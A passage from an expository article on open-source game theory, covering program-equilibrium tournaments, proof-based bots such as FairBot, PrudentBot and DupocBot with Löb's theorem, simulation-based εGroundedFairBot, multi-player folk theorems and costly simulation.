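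Neither of the two leaders in the repeats succeeded through mutual cooperation. Quinn expected many opponents to test how a program treats CooperateBot, since the announcement had given a test of that kind as its sample entry. To try to pass such tests, Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot, but it defected against everyone else. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of 1. The delay did not raise Quinn's own score, but it lowered a rival's, which matters in a contest with one prize. Selbram wanted a program that copied whatever the opponent did in simulation, with an extra check to catch opponents that did not simulate properly. Selbram expected many similar entries and a good deal of mutual cooperation, but the program never cooperated in the official run.

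The entrants' comments show how hard it was to use arbitrary code. Many programs ran the opponent's code with Scheme's built-in *eval* function instead of analysing its text. This handles renamed variables and rewritten code, but it fails against random programs, because an opponent that cooperates in the simulation may defect in the real game. Running the simulation several times helps but uses up the time limit. The entrant nshepperd wrote a replacement for *eval* that did not accept all the inputs the original did, so nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used *eval* itself. The program that came last looked for words such as "quine" in the opponent's text. Another entrant noticed that their simple program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but did not change it.

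These results partly reflect the entrants rather than the task. Several did not know Scheme, and others said they had little time. Those who wrote elaborate programs mostly prepared for other elaborate programs but met simple ones. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled reader of code, or a present-day language model, could do. It does show that strangers' programs did not come close to full cooperation, even though they all had complete access to each other's source code.

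### The 2014 tournament

The next year's organiser, who posted as tetronian2, stopped programs from reading each other's source code but still let them simulate each other. A program could call a supplied function that ran its opponent from any history of play it specified, with a time limit, and returned the opponent's move. The organiser chose Haskell partly because its type system makes it easy to restrict what a program can do. Even so, a participant found before the deadline that time limits could interfere with each other when one simulation ran inside another.

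The base game also changed, to matches of 100 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and five seconds per round. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the process repeated until one program remained or the survivors tied. The organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times with the 11 entries.

CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, they and the third-placed VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the final together, cooperated in every round and tied. All three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated only if it would. Pip, an entry of almost 500 lines that sorted opponents into many types, never got past the first stage.

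Simulation was most useful near the end of a match. Tit-for-tat can't punish a defection in round 100, the last round, but a program that simulates the last rounds in advance can punish that defection before it happens. One participant described a rule that defects if either player has ever defected. In round 98 it also simulates the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, and defects if either is a defection. A predictable opponent that defects by round 98 gains 2 points once and then loses at least 4. One that would defect only later gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds instead of 9. The best reply is therefore to cooperate throughout, and two copies of the rule do so. Their simulations end because each looks only at later rounds.

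But most of the cooperation probably came from repetition. SimHatingTitForTat, which never simulated anyone, had the second-highest average score in the first stage, and DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well as the joint winner. A commenter objected that the contest was not really about program equilibrium, and the organiser agreed, calling it "horribly misnamed". CliqueBot was also impossible in 2014, because programs that see only moves can't compare source code.

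## Programs that search for proofs about each other

CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one variable renamed. A program avoids this problem if it bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes such a program, called FairBot. It reads the opponent's source code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

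The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs because a number can encode any program or proof, and running a program or checking a proof is then a calculation.

Assuming that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore earns at most 3 against FairBot, and only by cooperating. So two FairBots form a program equilibrium if they cooperate with each other, though it is not obvious that they do.

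### The circle and Löb's theorem

Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other one will. It seems consistent for both to find a proof and cooperate, or for neither to find one and both to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty which would happen in a version of this problem. After about five minutes of discussion, about 95% predicted defection. Most reasoned that the proof would have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on without end.

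The two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. They do so because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if Peano Arithmetic proves "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" for some statement *X*, then it also proves *X*. *Open technical problem*, an online post about the theorem, compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy: if reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it.

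The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because Peano Arithmetic can't prove in general that everything it proves is true, even though this may well be the case. Cooperation between FairBots is a special case, because a proof that they cooperate would cause them to cooperate. The argument below also works if the two FairBots have different source code.

1. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
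2. Suppose *A* is provable. The second FairBot is searching for exactly this proof, so it finds it and cooperates, which makes *B* true. In the same way, if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
3. Suppose "*A* and *B*" is provable. Then *A* and *B* are each provable, and by step 2 both are true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 rely only on what the two programs' code does, so Peano Arithmetic can reproduce them. It therefore proves "if '*A* and *B*' is provable, then *A* and *B* are true".
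5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" as *X*. So "*A* and *B*" is provable.
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The first four steps assume only that certain things would follow if a proof of cooperation existed. Löb's theorem supplies the proof, using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. Peano Arithmetic can check that proof, so it proves both Ψ and the fact that Ψ is provable, and from these it proves that both programs cooperate. A proof of cooperation makes the programs cooperate, so if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This conclusion is Ψ itself, so the reasoning has proved Ψ, and cooperation follows without an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

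Mutual defection does not become self-fulfilling in the same way, because FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation and defects if that search fails.

Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. Two principals therefore don't need to write identical code, as long as each writes some version of FairBot.

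### Why PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because it's easy to prove that a program cooperates if it does nothing else. FairBot earns 3 from this but could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and defend that view with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into something much worse, but this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, the person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return. On this view, we may owe nothing to unconditional cooperators. Bargaining with the virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it.

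Critch and colleagues give a different reason, which concerns whole populations. Programs that exploit CooperateBots may drive them out, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

PrudentBot is a version of FairBot that exploits CooperateBot. It cooperates only if it finds proofs that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. A program needs some test of this kind to cooperate with FairBot while exploiting CooperateBot. If a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. A program that uses only what it can prove about how the opponent treats it therefore can't distinguish the two, so it must cooperate with both.

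PrudentBot runs the DefectBot test in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot shows why the axiom is needed. It defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both searches, it would not cooperate with copies of itself.

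The table shows the payoffs when these four programs meet, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore their input, so the four cells where they meet each other or themselves follow from the base game. FairBot and PrudentBot each cooperate only if they find a proof that their opponent cooperates. No such proof exists for DefectBot, because the statement is false, so both defect against it. FairBot finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too. PrudentBot finds the same proof but defects, because CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot. Two FairBots cooperate by the six-step argument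 above.

In the two remaining pairings, PrudentBot faces FairBot or a copy of itself. Both opponents defect against DefectBot, and the stronger system proves this, so PrudentBot's second condition holds. The first condition requires a proof that the opponent cooperates, and the opponent likewise cooperates only if it finds a proof that PrudentBot does. This is the same circularity as before, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

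PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program in the table, but no program of this type is best against all opponents. Whenever two of them behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet such a program in practice. But the sample entry in the 2013 tournament was fairly similar, since it tested how an opponent treats CooperateBot, and PrudentBot would have failed that test.

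### Proofs of limited length

A real computer can't run FairBot as described, because when no proof exists the search never ends. A limited version stops after checking every proof up to some maximum length *k*. Critch (2016; published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. In later papers, Critch and colleagues call the limited FairBot DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") instead searches for a proof that the opponent defects, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

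The limit on proof length can change the outcome. Suppose CupodBot plays DefectBot with a limit of 10 characters. DefectBot always defects, but no proof of this fits in 10 characters, so CupodBot finds none and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CupodBot defects.

In Critch's theorem, *X*(*k*) is a statement about programs with limit *k*, such as "two copies of DupocBot with limit *k* cooperate with each other". Suppose the proof system can show that, for every large enough *k*, *X*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of length *k* or less. Then *X*(*k*) does have such a proof for every *k* above some threshold. Two DupocBots meet this condition for the same reason as two FairBots, so they cooperate if *k* is large enough.

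A proof about a search can be short enough for the same search to find, because it only describes the search and doesn't carry it out. The description includes the number *k*, which takes few symbols to write even when *k* is huge. A billion, for example, has only ten digits. The rest of the argument also grows much more slowly than *k*, so for large *k* the proof fits easily within the search's length limit.

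Nobody knows how large *k* has to be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests first running a limited proof search for two specific programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. Until someone finds a usable bound, the theorem shows that a sufficient limit exists but gives a principal no way to choose one.

DupocBot also cooperates with programs other than copies of itself. Critch defines a broad class of programs, roughly those that always cooperate with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, and proves that they cooperate with each other regardless of how their code is written. If a program would cooperate but its code is too tangled for DupocBot to verify this within its proof-length limit, DupocBot defects.

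### Cooperative-looking programs that defect

Critch and colleagues show that two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. CupodBot never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect, whereas DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. A proof that both CupodBots defect would make both defect, so defection is self-fulfilling for them, as cooperation is for two DupocBots. When *k* is too small for either proof to fit, the results are reversed, and the CupodBots cooperate by default while the DupocBots defect.

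Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* lists pairs of CIMCICs, pairs of DupocBots and pairs of generalised PrudentBots as program equilibria with mutual cooperation.

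The results also hold when agents are uncertain about what the opponent will do. A probabilistic DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. For large *k* and *q* of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. At *q* = 0.9, that is at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random draws are independent.

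Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions adopt DupocBot's rule before they become transparent to each other. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they become transparent while each is still prepared to defect when it confidently predicts the other will, they may bring about the outcome they feared. This suggestion relies on an analogy, because the theorems don't cover human organisations, whose members can disagree about what the rules imply.

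The paper also sets out ten open problems. Some concern the proofs themselves, such as whether Löb's theorem has a simpler proof that refers to itself directly and doesn't need the sentence Ψ, and how proof lengths add up in longer arguments. Others are about populations of programs, or about games with more than two actions. The most basic concern the outcomes of particular matches. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. Löb's theorem does not help, since neither outcome would be self-fulfilling.

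### Settling DupocBot against CupodBot

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for every *k* using a specific proof system, where earlier work had relied on an unspecified system with certain properties. Their system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

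Swapping cooperation and defection throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot. Applying the swap to both players turns DupocBot against CupodBot into CupodBot against DupocBot, which is the same match with the players in reverse order. Each proof has a swapped counterpart of equal length, so every search succeeds or fails as before, and each action becomes its opposite. The two bots must therefore take opposite actions in this match. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot earns 5 and CupodBot earns 0.

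This argument, called transposition, needs no minimum value of *k* because it doesn't use Löb's theorem. It also implies that each program is searching for a proof of something true, since CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but that neither finds one within its limit.

Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument but saw that it was incomplete, because the letters for the two actions are not swapped inside the proof checker. A proof refers to a program by a number, and swapping two symbols doesn't change an ordinary number. To fix this, Duclaux and colleagues built the programs' names out of the action symbols, so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. Their result applies only to their proof system. A system that treated the two actions differently, for example by using longer expressions for one of them, would need a separate argument.

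They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which says that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this statement and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once *k* is large enough. This also settles another of the ten problems, the match between DupocBot and DIMCID, which ends in mutual defection.

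### PrudentBot and the cost of proving that a search failed

Another of the ten problems was whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one but could not determine how it plays against DupocBot or itself. Both matches end in mutual cooperation under one assumption about proof lengths and in mutual defection under the other.

The difficulty comes from the DefectBot test, in which PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To do this, it must prove that DupocBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails, which requires proving that the system has no proof of a contradiction with length up to about *k*. Such a proof exists for each *k*, but it might be longer than *k*. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by using stronger axioms. The only comparable change for the bounded PrudentBot would be a larger limit on proof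 length, but it uses the same limit for both searches.

Proving that a bounded proof search fails can require a proof longer than the search's own limit. One example is a program that searches for a proof of length at most *k* that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, so the proof would have proved something false. Assuming the proof system is sound, the search therefore fails and the program defects, but no proof of length at most *k* shows this.

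The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC raises the same question. Critch and colleagues had ruled out one of its four possible outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues show which proof-length facts would produce each of the other three. PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot and with itself, shown in the bottom right of the payoff table, is therefore established only for programs with no limit on proof length. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for limited versions with the right settings, but this remains unproved for PrudentBot, at least with one shared limit.

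### Checking the outcomes in Lean 4

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote the proof system, the programs and their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They covered all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself. They settled 69 and proved how the outcomes of the other nine depend on the open question about proof lengths.

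The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of Lean. People designed the definitions and theorem statements, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines prove that if a statement has a proof of a certain length, the system can prove that such a proof exists without using too many more symbols. The limited version of Löb's theorem requires this fact. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of the second proof grows in proportion to the length of the original. The Lean version proves a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for two DupocBots to cooperate at large *k*.

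The checked outcomes were also used to simulate how programs might spread. The simulation had eight programs, three of them copied from the 2013 tournament, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, with DupocBot present in every one. When two programs were added that defect only against DupocBot or only against CupodBot, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. These runs assumed that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs cooperated fully. Each program could read its opponent perfectly, but cooperation breaks down when programs learn too little about each other, according to the same paper.

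The simulation is encouraging evidence on one of the ten problems, which asks when a population containing DupocBots will come to reward cooperation that is easy to verify. But DupocBot was in the population from the start, and successful programs spread as complete copies, so the simulation doesn't show that agents learning by trial and error would discover such a program.

### Whether real programs could use these proofs

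None of these outcomes came from running DupocBot's search. The version in the 2022 paper checks every string of printable characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of 20 characters, and a useful proof would be far longer. Barasz and colleagues list impossibly long computations and the perfectly reliable exchange of source code among the artificial features of their setting, and say they have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

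Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If the first string that both programs try is the right proof, they cooperate in a fraction of a second. Real theorem provers also use heuristics to try promising candidates first. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a good search method could finish on an ordinary computer. They leave building them, and finding out how far the two programs could differ, as open problems. Checking a proof also takes much less computation than finding one, so principals who want others to trust their programs could publish suggested proofs along with the code.

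The Lean project makes this reply more convincing, because language models have now written long, correct proofs about these programs. But those proofs show, from outside, that a short enough proof exists. DupocBot needs the short proof itself during a match, and for some results the Lean work doesn't produce one. The opponents were also tiny programs written in a language designed for the purpose, unlike most commercial software.

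These results are harder to apply to neural networks. Critch and colleagues argue that an agent wouldn't have to use formal logic for their results to apply, provided that it can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how much effort those derivations take. A machine-learning system might be able to do this, but the agent it reads can still be a network whose behaviour nobody can derive from its weights. Duclaux and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such networks, will identify features that other agents can reason about.

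Until then, DupocBot would defect against every network whose cooperation it couldn't verify. In the terms used earlier, *q* and *r* would both be zero, so a network's principal would have no reason to make the network cooperate. The objection is much weaker when principals write their programs to be understood, which they have good reason to do if they expect to meet DupocBot.

An agent could also cooperate without a proof that its opponent will, if it is confident enough. Levine suggests basing that confidence on logical induction, which assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as more proofs become available. The agent would lose FairBot's guarantee, however, because its estimate could be wrong and the opponent could defect.

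## Programs that simulate each other

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, without proving anything about it. CopyBot is the obvious version:

```
CopyBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, but two CopyBots playing each other never finish. The first runs the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on, and no call can return an action until the call inside it does. FairBot avoids a similar circularity because a finite proof can establish what its opponent will do, whereas CopyBot has to carry out every step of a simulation that never ends.

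### Ending the chain at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's move.

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    otherwise:
        return opponent(εGroundedFairBot)
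```

When two copies of the program play each other, each call has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. The probability of exactly *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01. A chain can be very long, but the probability that it never ends is zero.

The last program in the chain cooperates outright. The program that ran it copies that action, as does each program above it, up to the real game. Both real programs therefore cooperate every time, not just with probability ε. This holds even if their code or values of ε differ, since the chain still ends in cooperation.

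*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post, gives a similar version in Python and lists long running times among its weaknesses. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) also called the back-and-forth somewhat wasteful, because two proof-based programs need only find one proof. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a good compiler could recognise that such a chain always ends in cooperation and skip the calls.

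### How small ε must be

Two copies of εGroundedFairBot form a program equilibrium only if neither principal gains by submitting a program that sometimes defects. Suppose the second principal's program defects against εGroundedFairBot with probability *d*. It receives the same input in the simulation and the real game, so it defects with probability *d* in both, but with separate random draws. εGroundedFairBot therefore defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*, independently of what the other program does in the real game.

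DefectBot has *d* = 1. It earns 5 when εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. Always cooperating earns 3. Pure defection therefore gains nothing over always cooperating when 1 + 4ε ≤ 3, which means ε ≤ 1/2.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Writing *k* for 1 − ε, its average payoff is

*U*(*d*) = 3(1 − *d*)(1 − *kd*) + *d*[5(1 − *kd*) + *kd*] = 3 + (2 − 3*k*)*d* − *kd*²

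When *d* is small, the *d*² term hardly matters, so defecting a little is profitable if 2 − 3*k* is positive, or equivalently if ε > 1/3. If ε is at most 1/3, neither term after the 3 can be positive, so no rate of defection is profitable. The condition for equilibrium is therefore ε ≤ 1/3.

The bounds differ because punishment reduces the payoffs of the two kinds of defector by different amounts. Defecting against a cooperator raises a program's payoff from 3 to 5, a gain of 2. If εGroundedFairBot defects while the other program is also defecting, the other program's payoff falls from 5 to 1, a loss of 4. If the other program is cooperating, its payoff falls from 3 to 0, a loss of 3. DefectBot always loses 4 when punished. An occasional defector usually loses 3, because the defection that triggered the punishment happened in a simulation with a different random draw, and the program is usually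 cooperating when the punishment comes.

| ε | Average nested simulations between two copies | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from defecting 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 2.893 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 2.921 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.993 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 3.014 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.045 |

At ε = 0.4, occasional defection yields a tiny profit, at most about 0.017 when the program defects one time in six, but any profit breaks the equilibrium. A principal can avoid this problem by choosing ε = 0.1, which leaves a wide margin and needs only nine simulations on average.

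εGroundedFairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which Filan thought "pretty sad". Oesterheld replied that CooperateBot may not be as naive as it looks. A principal might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that meets CooperateBot might then be inside the second program's simulation, where defecting would cost it cooperation in the real game. In an open tournament, where many entrants have barely thought about the game, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots.

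### Repeated games inside a single game

εGroundedFairBot is tit-for-tat played inside one game. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit-for-tat's first move, and copying the simulated opponent corresponds to its later moves. The matching repeated game ends with probability ε after each round.

The same two bounds on ε appear in the repeated game. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, which happens with probability 1 − ε. A single defection is therefore unprofitable when 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 1/3. A player who defects permanently gains 2 in the first round of defection and loses 2 in every later round. There are (1 − ε)/ε later rounds on average, so permanent defection is unprofitable when ε ≤ 1/2.

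Oesterheld extends the method to other two-player games. The principal picks a strategy consisting of a first move and a rule π for answering the opponent's previous move. The resulting program, εGroundedπBot, inherits properties of that strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. Hutter later trained learners whose policies have this form.

The rule can use only one past move, which excludes some well-known strategies. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever, needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' last moves. A program would have to run more simulations to get more information, and then it might not halt.

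### Three or more players

With three players, a program would naturally simulate both opponents. Each call then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, or 2(1 − ε) on average. At ε = 0.1 the average is 1.8, so the expected number of simulations ten levels down is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and it keeps growing with depth.

Cooper and colleagues show that such programs may never halt. Let *h* be the probability that a call halts. A call halts at once with probability ε, and otherwise halts only if both of its simulations do, so *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is *h* = ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 at ε = 0.1. Setting ε above 1/2 guarantees halting, but each program then ignores its opponents more than half the time.

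Sometimes programs can sustain cooperation by simulating just one opponent chosen at random. Consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Programs that cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise copy a randomly chosen opponent, sustain full cooperation for ε up to 1/3. They don't need to identify who defected first, because their own defection lowers every other player's payoff.

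This fails in games where it matters which player is punished. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 points from one and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or is punishing a defection by player 3.

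Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Every program starts with the same endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the count is two, so the program acts as if it were in the third round of a repeated game. To find the first round's moves, the program runs all the programs, including itself, on the list from 0.04 onwards. To find the second round's moves, it runs them on the list from 0.35 onwards. It then applies its rule to the full history. Each simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the simulations eventually end.

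The number of simulations still multiplies at every level of the tree, but most of them are duplicates. A program that stores and reuses each result has a finite average running time that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided its rule is quick to compute.

With this shared list, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. For any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax payoff, there is an equilibrium of these programs when ε is small enough. Feasible payoffs here include those that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

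However, sharing a list of random numbers requires some of the coordination that simulation was meant to avoid. The programs' code can differ, but they must all draw from the same list and use the numbers in the same way. If they choose different values of ε, they still halt, but they no longer behave like players in a repeated game. They must also punish any program that uses private random numbers, because the others can't reproduce its choices when they simulate it.

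### What simulation can't sustain without shared randomness

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own in its simulations, so two programs can reach different conclusions about a third. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, and if several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. The other two pirates can hold pirate 1 below 10 only if they both hire lawyers.

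With shared random numbers, they can do this, and full cooperation is an equilibrium. Without shared numbers, pirate 1 can profit by defecting three-quarters of the time. Pirate 1's program bases the choice on a random number that stays the same throughout each opponent's tree of simulations, so an opponent has a one-in-four chance of seeing no defection, however many rounds it simulates. The two opponents see the defection independently, so both see it only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 if they respond by hiring lawyers and 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both of which are better than 10.

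Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only through simulation can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates, provided the programs don't deliberately run forever to punish someone. Simulation therefore can't reproduce Tennenholtz's folk theorem in this setting. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain.

The full range is available in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. In these games, two punishers don't have to act at the same moment, because the harm each does is the same whatever the other does. The earlier example with a punishing player 1 is such a game, so its players can all cooperate even without a shared list.

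In some two-player games, a player must simulate its opponent more than once to make greed unprofitable. For example, a sender can keep $3 or send it to a receiver, where it doubles to $6. The receiver then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If the sender simulates the receiver once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver returns $4, a receiver that keeps everything with probability *d* earns an average of (1 − *d*)(2 + 4*d*) dollars. At *d* = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 it would earn by always returning $4. If the sender runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the receiver's average is (1 − *d*)²(2 + 4*d*), which is never more than $2. Both programs halt because the receiver's program always returns $4 and doesn't simulate anyone.

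### Paying to simulate

One-sided simulation avoids infinite regress, and Kovařík and colleagues study what happens when it costs money. They assume that simulation reveals the other player's exact action, including the result of any random choice, so a player can defect successfully only when the other chooses not to simulate. With εGroundedFairBot, occasional defection can go undetected.

In their trust game with Alice and the AI company, for example, each side earns $25,000 if the company is honest, as before. If the company cheats, Alice loses her $100,000 and the company earns $150,000. In the equilibrium with simulation, each side's behaviour makes the other indifferent between its options.

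- If the company cheats with probability *x*, simulating saves Alice an average of $100,000*x*, because she stays away when she sees that it will cheat. At a price of $7,000, she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when *x* = 7%.
- If Alice trusts blindly with probability *y*, cheating earns the company $150,000*y* on average, since she catches it whenever she simulates. It is indifferent between cheating and honesty when *y* = 1/6.

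The price therefore doesn't affect how often Alice simulates, as long as it is above zero and below $20,000, but a lower price makes the company cheat less often. At $1,000, the company cheats 1% of the time and Alice gains $23,750 on average. Above $20,000, she does better by staying away. If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always simulate, the company would always be honest, and the equilibrium in which she stays away would disappear.

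Kovařík and colleagues prove that this improvement is general when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. In such games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if that player had to commit to an action that the other could see. Simulation then creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that it lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The theorem also requires that whenever the simulator has several equally good replies, the other player doesn't care which it chooses.

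The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet the definition. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best reply. In this game, that is to defect whatever the other player does, so the simulator has no reason to give up any of its payoff to run a simulation.

Simulation can also leave both agents worse off. In one example, two people could start a business that earns each of them 100, and the second partner would protect the money with a four-letter password. Without simulation, they cooperate safely, because the first partner would have to guess among 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison. If simulating the second partner is easy, the first could learn the password and take the money. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

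The ability to simulate another player can hurt the player who has it, even when simulation is free and voluntary. In the game below, the simulator chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. With simulation, the column player can choose Right, knowing that a simulator who sees this will play Up. In this new equilibrium, the simulator gets 1 and the column player gets 2. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which either player can gain only if the simulator must give up some payoff to simulate, but not so much that simulating is never worthwhile.

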